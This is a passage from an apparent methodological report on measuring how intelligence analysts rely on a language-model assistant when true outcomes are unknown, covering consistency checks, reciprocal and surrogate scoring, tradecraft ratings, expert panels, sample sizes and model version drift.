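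Suppose an agency randomly assigns 200 border posts to analysts with the aid and 200 to analysts without it. The ministry reinforces a post whenever its analyst warns of an attack and otherwise leaves it alone.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given, post reinforced | 60 | 70 |
| No warning, attack occurs | 20 | 10 |
| No warning, no attack | 120 | 120 |

Nobody knows how many of the warnings were false alarms. But because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of posts that would have stayed quiet without reinforcements. Analysts in each group correctly gave no warning at 120 of those posts. If each group had 150 such posts, its analysts gave 30 false alarms, and if it had 170, they gave 50. Either way, the number of false alarms is the same in both groups, and analysts with the aid missed ten fewer attacks. Leaving chance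 aside, the aid lowered the error rate by 5 percentage points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method in a trial of a risk assessment system for bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Showing judges the system's recommendations made them agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not measurably change how often their decisions were wrong.

The method assumes that the aid affects events only through the decision to warn. That would be false if analysts with the aid wrote more specific warnings and the ministry defended those posts better. The method also gives only the net effect on errors. An aid that led analysts to accept ten wrong recommendations and ten correct ones could show no effect. A researcher who wants separate rates of over- and under-reliance therefore still has to find out when the advice was right, or put bounds on how often it was.

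## Scoring reliance when no outcome will come

Some judgments are never confirmed or refuted, and neither are any similar ones. For example, nobody may ever confirm whether an armed group has a secret foreign sponsor. A researcher can still check whether an analyst's probabilities contradict each other, how close they are to other people's, and how well the analyst argues for them. To study reliance, the researcher applies the same check to the analyst's work before and after the analyst sees the aid's advice.

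### Probabilities that contradict each other

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent. The answers to other related questions also limit each other. For instance, an attack by the end of June can't be more likely than an attack by the end of December. If an aid's answers break such a rule, the evidence cannot have supported all of them.

Suppose an aid gives a 70 percent chance that the armed group has a foreign sponsor and, when asked later, a 50 percent chance that the group has none. These add up to 120 percent, and the closest pair that adds up to 100 is 60 and 40. The table adds the Brier scores for the two questions.

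| | Aid's answers (70 and 50) | Repaired answers (60 and 40) |
|---|---|---|
| The group has a sponsor | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| The group has no sponsor | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The repaired answers, 60 and 40, score better than the aid's figures whether or not the group has a sponsor. A researcher can therefore prove, without an outcome, that an analyst who started at 60 and 40 made a mistake by adopting the aid's figures. This proof works only for analysts who started within about a point of 60 and 40. For an analyst who started at 40 and 60, adopting the aid's figures would improve the score from 0.72 to 0.34 if the group has a sponsor and worsen it from 0.32 to 0.74 if it does not.

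The researcher can still test whether analysts notice the contradiction. Each analyst answers both questions, with unrelated questions in between, and then revises each answer after seeing the aid's answer. A randomly chosen control group sees consistent advice of 60 and 40. If the final answers add up to 110 percent on average with the contradictory advice and 102 percent with the consistent advice, the analysts have passed on 8 of the aid's 20 points above 100 percent, or 40 percent of the excess. The researcher should also look at each analyst's total, because the same average could mean that four in ten copied both figures or that everyone moved part of the way.

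Checking whether the probabilities of two opposites add up to 100 percent may be too easy a test. In the tribes experiment, where the probabilities for four tribes added up to far more than 100 percent, Mandel and colleagues also asked the same analysts whether the person was friendly or hostile. Those two probabilities added up to 95 percent on average with ACH and 98 percent without it. A researcher could therefore ask about three or more possible sponsors, or use a conditional question. For example, an aid might give a 50 percent chance that a group has a sponsor, an 80 percent chance that it will get drones if it has one, and a 25 percent chance of both. These probabilities are inconsistent because the first two imply a 40 percent chance of both (0.5 × 0.8), but few analysts would notice without doing the calculation.

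### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten rules of this kind to language models. They measured each contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. A model failed a check if the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite 60 percent. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites more than half the time. Newer models may do better, so a researcher should test the aid that analysts will use.

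Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores, but the strength and direction of the link depended on which rule was used to check for contradictions. For the conditional rule, the correlation between contradictions and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule about opposites, it was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where models with more contradictions were, if anything, more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested only a small selection of models, and they acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

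They also tried adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who gives every event a 50 percent chance would pass several of the checks, including the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent.

Other researchers have used consistency to decide whose estimates to trust. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked people several related questions, adjusted each person's answers to be consistent with one another, and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. This method improved the combined forecasts by up to 30 percent over a simple average. In the tribes experiment, however, it did slightly worse than giving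 all 50 analysts equal weight.

*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) suggests when weighting people's judgments by their consistency should work. It reanalyses data from 58 students who judged whether related statements were true, such as that the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. Weighting by consistency reduced the average error by up to 21.4 percent, and it worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. People who knew the answer could stay consistent without remembering what they had said earlier, while those who were guessing often couldn't. But people who were confident and wrong were consistent too, and a person's consistency on other questions was a much weaker guide to accuracy.

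An aid could break this link between consistency and knowledge. An analyst who copies a complete set of figures from an aid will be as consistent as the aid without knowing any more about the subject. Training can also increase consistency. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) reports that 43 analysts gave more consistent probabilities immediately after brief instruction. If an agency introduces training and an aid together, a researcher needs a group that receives only the training to separate the two effects.

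### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters usually have a reason to be careful because an outcome will eventually show how well they did. When no outcome will come, a researcher can reward them for predicting what other careful people will say.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize is larger the closer they get. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question properly, their best strategy is to research it too and report what they find.

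Rewarding people for giving matching answers can produce more than one stable outcome. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do the research and answer 500 million, or all skip it and answer zero. In either case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one participant will always do the research, expects careful people to reach the same answer, and considers the prize worth the effort.

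In an experiment with 1,284 online participants, people forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including oil prices and Covid-19 cases. Some could win a prize for being close to the outcomes, others for being close to the forecasts of a group of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random prize draw. The first two groups were about equally accurate, with median errors of −0.53 and −0.52, compared with −0.34 for the control group, on a standardised scale where lower is better. On a second measure that included participants' uncertainty ranges, those scored against outcomes did somewhat better than those scored against superforecasters (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

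This experiment is good evidence that predicting skilled forecasters' answers can motivate people almost as well as predicting outcomes. But the questions were public and short-term, the kind superforecasters are usually good at, so it does not show that skilled people will converge on the truth about something a government is hiding.

Secret information is a particular problem because an analyst who has seen an intercept that the other group hasn't is most likely to win the prize by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 percent. With a restricted intelligence source, each person's chance might be 1 percent, and the chance that they all miss it would be 61 percent.

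For a reliance study, the researcher could ask a separate group of experts for their own estimates, then see whether the aid's advice moves analysts closer to that group's median. The experts must work without the aid, because if everyone can consult it, its answer is an obvious guess at what everyone else will say, and analysts can win the prize by copying it.

### Proxy and surrogate scoring

Proxy scoring replaces the missing outcome with an estimate based on other people's forecasts. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a version that averages the forecasts and moves the result further from 50 percent. Suppose the resulting proxy is a 75 percent chance that the armed group has a sponsor. If an analyst moves from 20 to 60 percent on the aid's advice, the squared distance from the proxy falls from 0.30 to 0.02. Honest answers score best if the proxy is unbiased, meaning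 its errors average to zero.

Surrogate scoring can use a biased stand-in for the truth, as long as the researcher knows how often it is wrong. The method in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) corrects the score for those errors. Suppose a yes-or-no label is wrong 20 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. If the label says yes, the corrected Brier score is:

corrected score = (0.8 × score if the answer is yes − 0.2 × score if the answer is no) ÷ 0.6

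If the label is no, the two scores swap places. An estimate of 60 percent therefore gets a corrected score of 0.09 when the label is yes and 0.43 when it is no. If the true answer is yes, the label will be yes 80 percent of the time, and the corrected score will average 0.16, which is the Brier score the estimate would have received against the true answer.

Researchers seldom have labels with known error rates for questions about secrets. The method in *Replication Markets* (2020) estimates both the labels and their error rates from all participants' predictions across many questions. The paper compares the resulting scores with ordinary Brier scores on predictions about art prices whose true answers were known.

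The correction fails if the labels contain the same errors as the forecast it scores. This can happen if a forged document or the aid itself has misled all the participants, and it is also a problem with an expert panel's verdicts.

### Bayesian truth serum

Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, can reward an unpopular answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. People earn points if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and further points for accurate predictions.

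Suppose 35 of 100 analysts say that the armed group has a sponsor, but the typical prediction was 20. The score for that answer is the natural logarithm of 35 ÷ 20, or 0.56. The score for "no sponsor" is the natural logarithm of 65 ÷ 80, or −0.21. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than predicted.

People usually think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so they should expect it to score well under this rule. Honest answers score best if the group is large, the others answer honestly, and everyone starts from the same background beliefs and treats their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. They also describe a related method, choice-matching, in which a person's score depends partly on the predictions of others who chose the same answer.

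The method is attractive for intelligence work because the 35 analysts may know something the others do not. But they may instead have used an aid that the others have never heard of. If the aid gave them all the same wrong answer, that answer would still be surprisingly common. A researcher should therefore record who used the aid and check whether the answer remains surprisingly common among the analysts who did not use it.

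### Rating the analysis against tradecraft standards

A researcher can also judge how an analyst reached a conclusion. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203 includes nine criteria for good analytic methods, or tradecraft. For example, a report should describe the quality of its sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Raters score reports on most of the criteria from "poor" to "excellent".

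In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether raters agree. After two hours of training, fifteen people with experience of marking essays rated 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when almost none of the variation in their scores comes from differences between the reports.

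| Ratings used for each report | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater | 0.37 |
| Average of two raters | 0.50 |
| Average of three raters | 0.61 |
| Average of fifteen raters | 0.90 |

Dropping the criterion on visual information raised the figure for three raters to 0.76. A reliance study should therefore use at least three raters and leave out criteria that do not suit its reports.

Agreement among the raters does not show that they are measuring good reasoning. Several complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking. One thought it gave too much credit for adding headings and separating information, and another said a report could score very highly for a clear message without answering the question. A language model can easily help a writer add headings, separate information and state a clear message.

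### Whether highly rated analysis is more accurate

*The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) compared such ratings with outcomes for 105 assessments of real security issues from a training course for analysts in the Dutch armed forces. After practice and revisions to the instructions, two raters reached good agreement on a test set of ten reports (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84). They then divided the remaining reports between them and scored each on seven of the nine criteria. The average score was 8.2 out of 21.

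Assessments with higher ratings tended to have better Brier scores, but the link was modest. The rank correlation was −0.36, equivalent to about 13 percent of the variation in ranks. The difference was clearer when the researchers excluded forecasts of about 50 percent and compared successes, where the more likely result happened, with failures. The effect size was −0.50, which means a randomly chosen success would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure about three times in four. But the published group sizes imply that there were only 17 failures, compared with 63 successes.

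Ratings for sourcing, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives, and relevance had no measurable link with Brier scores, although the first three are among the habits agencies most want in analysts. The raters scored the reports before looking up the outcomes, but they may have remembered some outcomes from the news, which could have influenced their ratings.

The study is some evidence that good tradecraft correlates with accuracy among trainees, but it can't show that one causes the other. Able trainees may both forecast well and write well. If so, an aid that improves the writing would raise the ratings without improving the forecasts. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that some accepted tradecraft practices may even make analysis worse.

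Neither rating study scored whether a report explains why a judgment has changed or stayed the same, which is the criterion most relevant to reliance. They had no earlier judgments to compare. A reliance study has them because it records each analyst's first answer. The researcher can ask why an analyst moved from 20 to 60 percent, then have the explanation scored by raters who don't know what the aid advised. "The aid found two payments that I had missed" is a better reason than "the aid seemed confident", if the payments are in the file.

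Raters should check such claims against the original documents. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit warns that language models may invent sources and asks how anyone could verify that the models' summaries meet the directive's standards.

### When a wrong answer scores well

An answer can be consistent, popular and well argued but still wrong. Suppose the armed group has no foreign sponsor, but a rival government has forged payment records to suggest that it does. An analyst doubts the records at first, but then adopts the aid's fluent assessment, which treats them as genuine.

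| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sponsor | 35% | 80% |
| Chance of no sponsor | 75% | 20% |
| Excess over 100 percent | 10 points | None |
| Distance from other experts' median of 75 percent | 40 points | 5 points |
| Tradecraft rating out of 21 | 8 | 14 |
| Brier score for "sponsor", if anyone knew the truth | 0.12 | 0.64 |

All three substitute measures improve while the analyst's estimate gets much worse. Combining them would not help, because the aid improves all three for reasons unrelated to whether the group has a sponsor. An agency that rewarded analysts for these scores could encourage them to copy the aid.

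These measures are arguably better at finding faults than at confirming good judgment. Two contradictory probabilities cannot both be right, and a report that cites a payment missing from the file contains an error. A researcher can therefore plant such faults in the aid's advice and count how many analysts pass them on. For example, 60 analysts might receive an assessment that cites a document for a claim the document doesn't contain, while another 60 receive the same assessment without that claim. If 45 of the first group repeat the claim and none of the second group make it, three-quarters of the first group accepted a claim they could have checked. They over-relied on the aid for that claim, whether or not the group they were assessing has a sponsor. The test doesn't show how many of them would have caught a forged payment record, because the aid would have quoted the record correctly.

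Comparing analysts' estimates can also reveal that the aid has made them less independent, which no single report would show. Suppose 20 analysts give estimates from 20 to 80 percent without the aid, and another 20, chosen at random from the same office, give estimates from 65 to 75 percent with it. The aid may have given the second group good evidence, or they may all have copied its estimate of 70. Either way, a manager would be wrong to count their agreement as 20 independent opinions.

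## Combining the methods in one study

An agency that wants to know whether its analysts rely appropriately on a language-model assistant will need more than one source of correct answers. The table compares the options.

| Method | Truth it supplies | Judgments it reaches | Main bias | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | An answer the researcher wrote or calculated | Any kind, but none of them real | Evidence is tidier than real reporting | None |
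| Varied accuracy | Only the aid's overall accuracy | Any, if that accuracy carries over | The aid may do worse on new questions | None |
| Past cases | The outcome, from later evidence | Old questions that were settled | Hindsight, and aids that know the outcome | None once files are released |
| Forecasting questions | The outcome, under a written rule | Dated, observable events | Secrets, causes and distant events are missing | Weeks to months |
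| Expert panel | A verdict in place of the outcome | Most judgments with a file to read | The panel may share the aid's mistakes | Weeks |
| Bounds and reweighting | A range or an adjusted estimate | Unresolved judgments | Reweighting assumes they resemble resolved ones | Until enough others resolve |
| Consistency, peer and tradecraft checks | None, though they expose some faults | Any | They can reward a fluent or popular error | None |

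Invented scenarios, forecasting questions and an expert panel combine well because their main biases differ. Past cases are a weaker choice because a language model's training data may include their outcomes.

### Three parts with the same analysts

Suppose the agency can recruit 60 analysts for a year. In every part of the study, analysts record a yes-or-no answer and a probability, see the assistant's answer and probability, and then record their final ones. The yes-or-no answers give an over-reliance rate for each part, and the probabilities give Brier scores.

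1. **Live forecasts, months 1 to 9.** The researcher assigns questions that resolve within six months. Public sources settle some of them, and the agency's own later reporting settles the rest.
2. **Real judgments, months 1 to 9.** The researcher draws a random sample of the questions analysts are already working on and records their first answers before they open the assistant. A panel later judges the cases without seeing the assistant's output or the analysts' answers.
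3. **Invented scenarios, month 10.** A random half of the analysts use a version of the assistant that is wrong in 5 percent of disagreements. The other half use one that is wrong in 60 percent. The researcher chooses the answers, has the assistant argue for them, and tells each group how accurate its version is.

The scenarios come last because analysts who have just used a deliberately bad assistant may distrust the real one.

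### How many analysts the study needs

A study with 30 analysts and 40 disagreement cases per analyst has 1,200 cases. If the assistant is wrong in 5 percent of them, only 60 cases can reveal over-reliance. An observed over-reliance rate of 30 percent would then have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, if the cases are independent.

They are not independent, because some analysts are more trusting than others. The margin for a rate *p* is:

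margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*]

Here *n* is the number of wrong-advice cases, *m* is the number per analyst, and *r* is the correlation between the same analyst's responses to two such cases. If each analyst either always accepts wrong advice or always rejects it, *r* is 1.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment with an automated aid that recommended manoeuvres, and its results give a rough estimate of *r*. Each participant received eight wrong recommendations. One group followed 60.6 percent of them, with a standard error of 5.5 points, and the other followed 51.3 percent, with a standard error of 6.4. If the groups were the same size, these standard errors are 1.7 and 1.9 times what they would be for independent cases, which implies an *r* of about 0.3. The table uses that value for 30 analysts and an over-reliance rate of 30 percent.

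| Share of disagreements in which the assistant is wrong | Wrong-advice cases | Margin if cases are independent | Margin if *r* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 11.6 points | 13.2 points |
| 10% | 120 | 8.2 | 11.3 |
| 20% | 240 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| 30% | 360 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 600 | 3.7 | 9.5 |

Ten times as many wrong answers narrow the realistic margin by less than a third. Doubling the number of analysts to 60 while leaving the error rate at 5 percent narrows it slightly more, to 9.3 points. The agency should therefore recruit more analysts before it makes the assistant worse. Recruiting them may be hard because an agency may have only a few dozen analysts on a subject, whereas the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average.

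The wrong advice should also cover many different questions, because 60 responses to the same two wrong answers reveal little about any others.

Each analyst would have to answer about 130 questions to disagree with the assistant 40 times. This assumes that analysts are right 70 percent of the time, that their errors are unrelated to the assistant's, and that the assistant is wrong in 5 percent of disagreements, which makes it about 98 percent accurate overall. To fit in that many questions, the scenarios have to be short, or each has to contain several questions.

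With 30 analysts on each version and the same *r*, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 19 percentage points between the versions in how often analysts switch to the assistant's answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold than usual for new claims about AI, p < 0.005, which raises the detectable difference to about 25 points. That is still sensitive enough here, because analysts should follow one version in nearly every disagreement and the other in fewer than half. A difference too small to detect would therefore suggest that analysts adjust their reliance too little.

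### What a higher error rate costs in realism

People who see many errors may start looking for them. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a letter T among similar shapes, with help from a simulated system that drew a box around its suggestion. In one experiment, 208 people used versions that were 50 to 95 percent accurate. When the system was right half the time, people noticed almost every box drawn around the wrong shape. When it was right 95 percent of the time, they noticed a smaller share of the wrong boxes, although checking a box took only a glance.

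A study that raises the error rate may therefore find less over-reliance than occurs at the agency, though how much less is uncertain. In a follow-up experiment with accuracies of 70, 80 and 90 percent, Matzen and colleagues found no clear effect of accuracy on how often people caught the errors.

Researchers can make a high error rate less obvious by starting with correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a simulated aid. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. According to the review, the comparison is sound, but the figures should not be applied directly to practice, where readers would use a real tool.

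An agency could use the same opening and then raise the error rate to perhaps 10 percent of disagreements, which gives about half of the possible gain in precision. The live forecasts provide a check, because the assistant makes only its own errors in them.

### Checking the panel against later outcomes

Some of the real judgments will resolve after the panel has ruled on them. The researcher should include as many of these as possible and compare the panel's verdicts with the outcomes. Judgments about present facts, such as whether a site held weapons, suit this comparison best, because a sound forecast can still turn out wrong by chance.

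The figure the researcher needs most is *a*, the share of correct advice that the panel mistakenly labels wrong. The corrected over-reliance rate is:

(followed advice labelled wrong − *a* × all followed advice) ÷ (all advice labelled wrong − *a* × all advice)

If the panel misses wrong advice equally often whether analysts followed or rejected it, the miss rate cancels out.

Suppose the panel labels as wrong 80 percent of wrong advice and 10 percent of correct advice. Suppose also that analysts follow 30 percent of wrong advice and 80 percent of correct advice. The table shows the results for 1,000 disagreements.

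| | Assistant wrong in 5% | Assistant wrong in 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice labelled wrong | 40 | 240 |
| Correct advice labelled wrong | 95 | 70 |
| Over-reliance rate before correction | 65% | 41% |
| Corrected, with *a* at its true value of 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Corrected, with *a* estimated at 8% | 47% | 33% |
| Corrected, with *a* estimated at 11% | 11% | 28% |

When the assistant is rarely wrong, most of the advice the panel labels wrong is actually correct, and even a tiny error in *a* makes the correction useless. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to search police crash reports for rare cases, warns of the same problem. The researcher should therefore give the panel more of the kinds of question that the assistant often got wrong in the live forecasts. The researcher can then report the over-reliance rate for those kinds of question and use the scenarios for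 the rest.

Applying the value of *a* from resolved judgments to unresolved ones assumes that the panel mislabels correct advice equally often in both. A report should state this assumption plainly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so for a similar step. It measures an AI classifier's error rates on pairs of comments that included AI-written reviews of scientific papers, then applies those rates to pairs written only by people, and it calls this transfer plausible but untested.

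The assumption can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models' answers to biology questions, with another model as the judge. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, so using a single set of error rates for both made the more accurate model look less accurate.

The researcher can check the resolved judgments for signs that the panel's error rate varies. If the panel mislabels 5 percent of correct advice on troop movements but 20 percent on weapons programmes, the two topics need separate error rates. If it does worse on judgments that took nine months to resolve than on those that took one month, it will probably do even worse on those that never resolve.

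The panel may also miss wrong advice more often when analysts followed it, since a good forgery can fool both the analysts and the panel. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 30 percent of disagreements, and the panel notices 60 percent of the wrong advice that analysts followed and 90 percent of the wrong advice they rejected. The corrected rate is 21 percent instead of 30.

Measuring this difference takes many confirmed errors. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that 100 confirmed cases are enough to measure a detection rate of about 85 percent to within 8.5 points. If an assistant is wrong in 5 percent of disagreements, collecting 100 errors would take about 2,000 resolved disagreements, far more than most agencies will have. Most researchers will therefore have to assume several values for the difference and report the result for each.

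### When the parts agree or conflict

Before trying to explain a conflict between results, the researcher should check that it exists. If two estimates of over-reliance are 30 and 42 percent, each with a margin of error of 13 points, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the forecasts give an over-reliance rate of 40 percent and the panel gives 15 percent, both with narrow margins of error. The resolved judgments that the panel also assessed can help explain the gap. If the outcomes of those judgments give 40 percent and the panel's labels give 15 percent, the panel probably shares the assistant's mistakes and underestimates over-reliance in the unresolved judgments. If the panel's labels also give 40 percent, the panel method works for that kind of question, and analysts may really rely on the assistant less when they judge secrets.

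If the over-reliance rate is low in the scenarios but high in the forecasts, there are at least two possible explanations. The scenarios may make the assistant's errors too easy to spot, and the forecasts count some bad luck as over-reliance. The researcher can repeat the comparison using only forecasts above 90 or below 10 percent, where luck matters less. If the gap disappears, bad luck is the more likely explanation.

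Analysts may also err in opposite directions on different subjects, for example by giving the assistant too little weight on elections and too much on weapons programmes. General advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, would then make one of the two problems worse, so the agency should give separate guidance for each subject.

If all three parts agree, the agency can be much more confident than after any one of them. It should still be less confident than after three separate studies, because the same analysts took part in every part and knew that someone was recording their answers.

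### Counting missed warnings and false alarms separately

Overall accuracy counts every error equally. Ish and colleagues point out that this is wrong for a missile-warning system, where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. Attacks are also rare, so a system that never raises an alarm can still be highly accurate.

In another of their examples, 10,000 images arrive each day, ten of them useful, and an analyst can review 100. With a system that is 98 percent accurate, the analyst finds three useful images a day. With one that is 99 percent accurate, the analyst finds one, because that system misses more of the useful images.

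A study of reliance has the same problem, because over-reliance and under-reliance can each cause both kinds of error.

| | Missed warning | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Over-reliance** | Analyst accepts wrong reassurance | Analyst accepts a wrong warning |
| **Under-reliance** | Analyst rejects a correct warning | Analyst rejects correct reassurance |

Analysts may be much better at catching a system's false alarms than its misses. In experiments by Matzen and colleagues, a false alarm put a box around the wrong shape, which people could check at once. When the system missed a target, people had to search the whole image, and they found fewer of those targets than people who had no system.

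Businesses can combine the two kinds of error by giving each a price. Ish and colleagues doubt that this works in intelligence, since a false alarm disrupts normal operations while a missed attack costs lives and equipment, and the two have no common unit. A researcher can avoid setting a price by reporting the point at which the conclusion changes. Suppose analysts make these errors in 200 disagreements with each of two assistants:

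| | Missed warnings | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10 | 50 | 70% |
| Assistant B | 16 | 30 | 77% |

Assistant B leads to six more missed warnings and 20 fewer false alarms. Assistant A is therefore better if one missed warning is worse than about 3.3 false alarms (20 ÷ 6). Officials can decide whether a missed warning is that much worse, preferably before they know which assistant their answer favours.

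Participants also need to know that missed warnings and false alarms differ in seriousness, so the scenarios should state what each would lead to. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found no difference in how people responded to the two kinds of AI error in a simulated medical task, and suggests that the participants, who were not medical experts, may have considered both equally serious.

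Estimating separate rates for warnings and reassurance requires more data. If the 60 wrong-advice cases divide evenly between the two, each rate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, before accounting for repeated measures.

### When the assistant changes during the study

The language models available to researchers can change substantially within a year. By the second round of the audit in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), only one of the four models from the first round was still available under the same name. If the assistant changes between the forecasts and the scenarios, the researcher can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the task or the model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls this version-drift confounding. The researcher in *Beyond accuracy* (2026) had this problem after repeating some tests five months later under a model name that did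 not specify a fixed version.

Updates can change a model's judgments for better or worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of old and new model versions as essay graders. All five updates changed how severely the model graded. Two also improved its agreement with human graders, and two reduced it.

The safest choice is a model that the agency runs on its own computers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a model with downloadable weights stays the same for as long as the user keeps it. The agency should also freeze the assistant's instructions and search software. Live questions depend on new information, so the agency can't freeze the reporting that the assistant searches. It should therefore save every answer the assistant gives.

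Specifying the version of a company-hosted model helps but may not be enough to keep its behavior constant. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a model that its developer documents as fixed, but one part of the measured bias halved during the study while another part did not change. A single accuracy figure could miss such a change, so the researcher should put the same hundred or so test questions to the assistant every week and track missed warnings and false alarms separately. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed test prompts revealed within hours that a provider had restricted access to one of the models.

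If the agency must upgrade the assistant, it can give the new version to a random half of the analysts for a month while the others keep the old one. This shows whether the upgrade changed how much analysts rely on the assistant. The researcher should report results for each version separately and check the panel again, because the mistakes the new version shares with the panel may be different.

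Freezing the assistant also risks making the results outdated. By the time they arrive, analysts may be using a much better model, and the right amount of reliance will have changed. Ish and colleagues recommend re-evaluating AI systems regularly after deployment. The agency could repeat the scenarios with each new version, since they involve no waiting, and run the full study less often.

### What the report must state

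Readers need enough detail to judge what the results apply to. The examples below are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the answer key | The researcher's plot for the scenarios, written resolution rules for the forecasts, and three panellists for the real judgments |
| Share of judgments unscored | Of 500 sampled judgments, 140 resolved, 310 received only a panel verdict and 50 (10 percent) received neither |
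| Aid version and accuracy | One frozen version, right in 88 percent of all resolved questions and 71 percent of disagreements |
| Order of answer and advice | Analysts answered first, then saw the advice, in all three parts |
| Claim the data can bear | A rate with its margin, the analysts and questions it covers, and the assumptions behind it |

The researcher should write down the measures, the exclusions and the intended claim before collecting data. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a public registry for this. An agency with a classified study could give the plan to an inspector outside the research team instead.

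The same guidelines suggest a standard form for claims, which includes the people, the task, the AI system, the comparison, the size of the effect and the period. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, adds that researchers should report what a small study lacks the power to show.

In the invented example, the agency could write: "In scenarios about armed groups, 30 analysts followed wrong advice from this version of the AI 30 percent of the time, plus or minus 13 percentage points. The panel's verdicts suggest a similar rate on real judgments about armed groups, if the panel errs as often on unresolved cases as on resolved ones. We had too few cases to compare missed warnings with false alarms, and we did not test judgments about nuclear programmes." These findings would not support a claim that the agency's analysts rely on AI appropriately.
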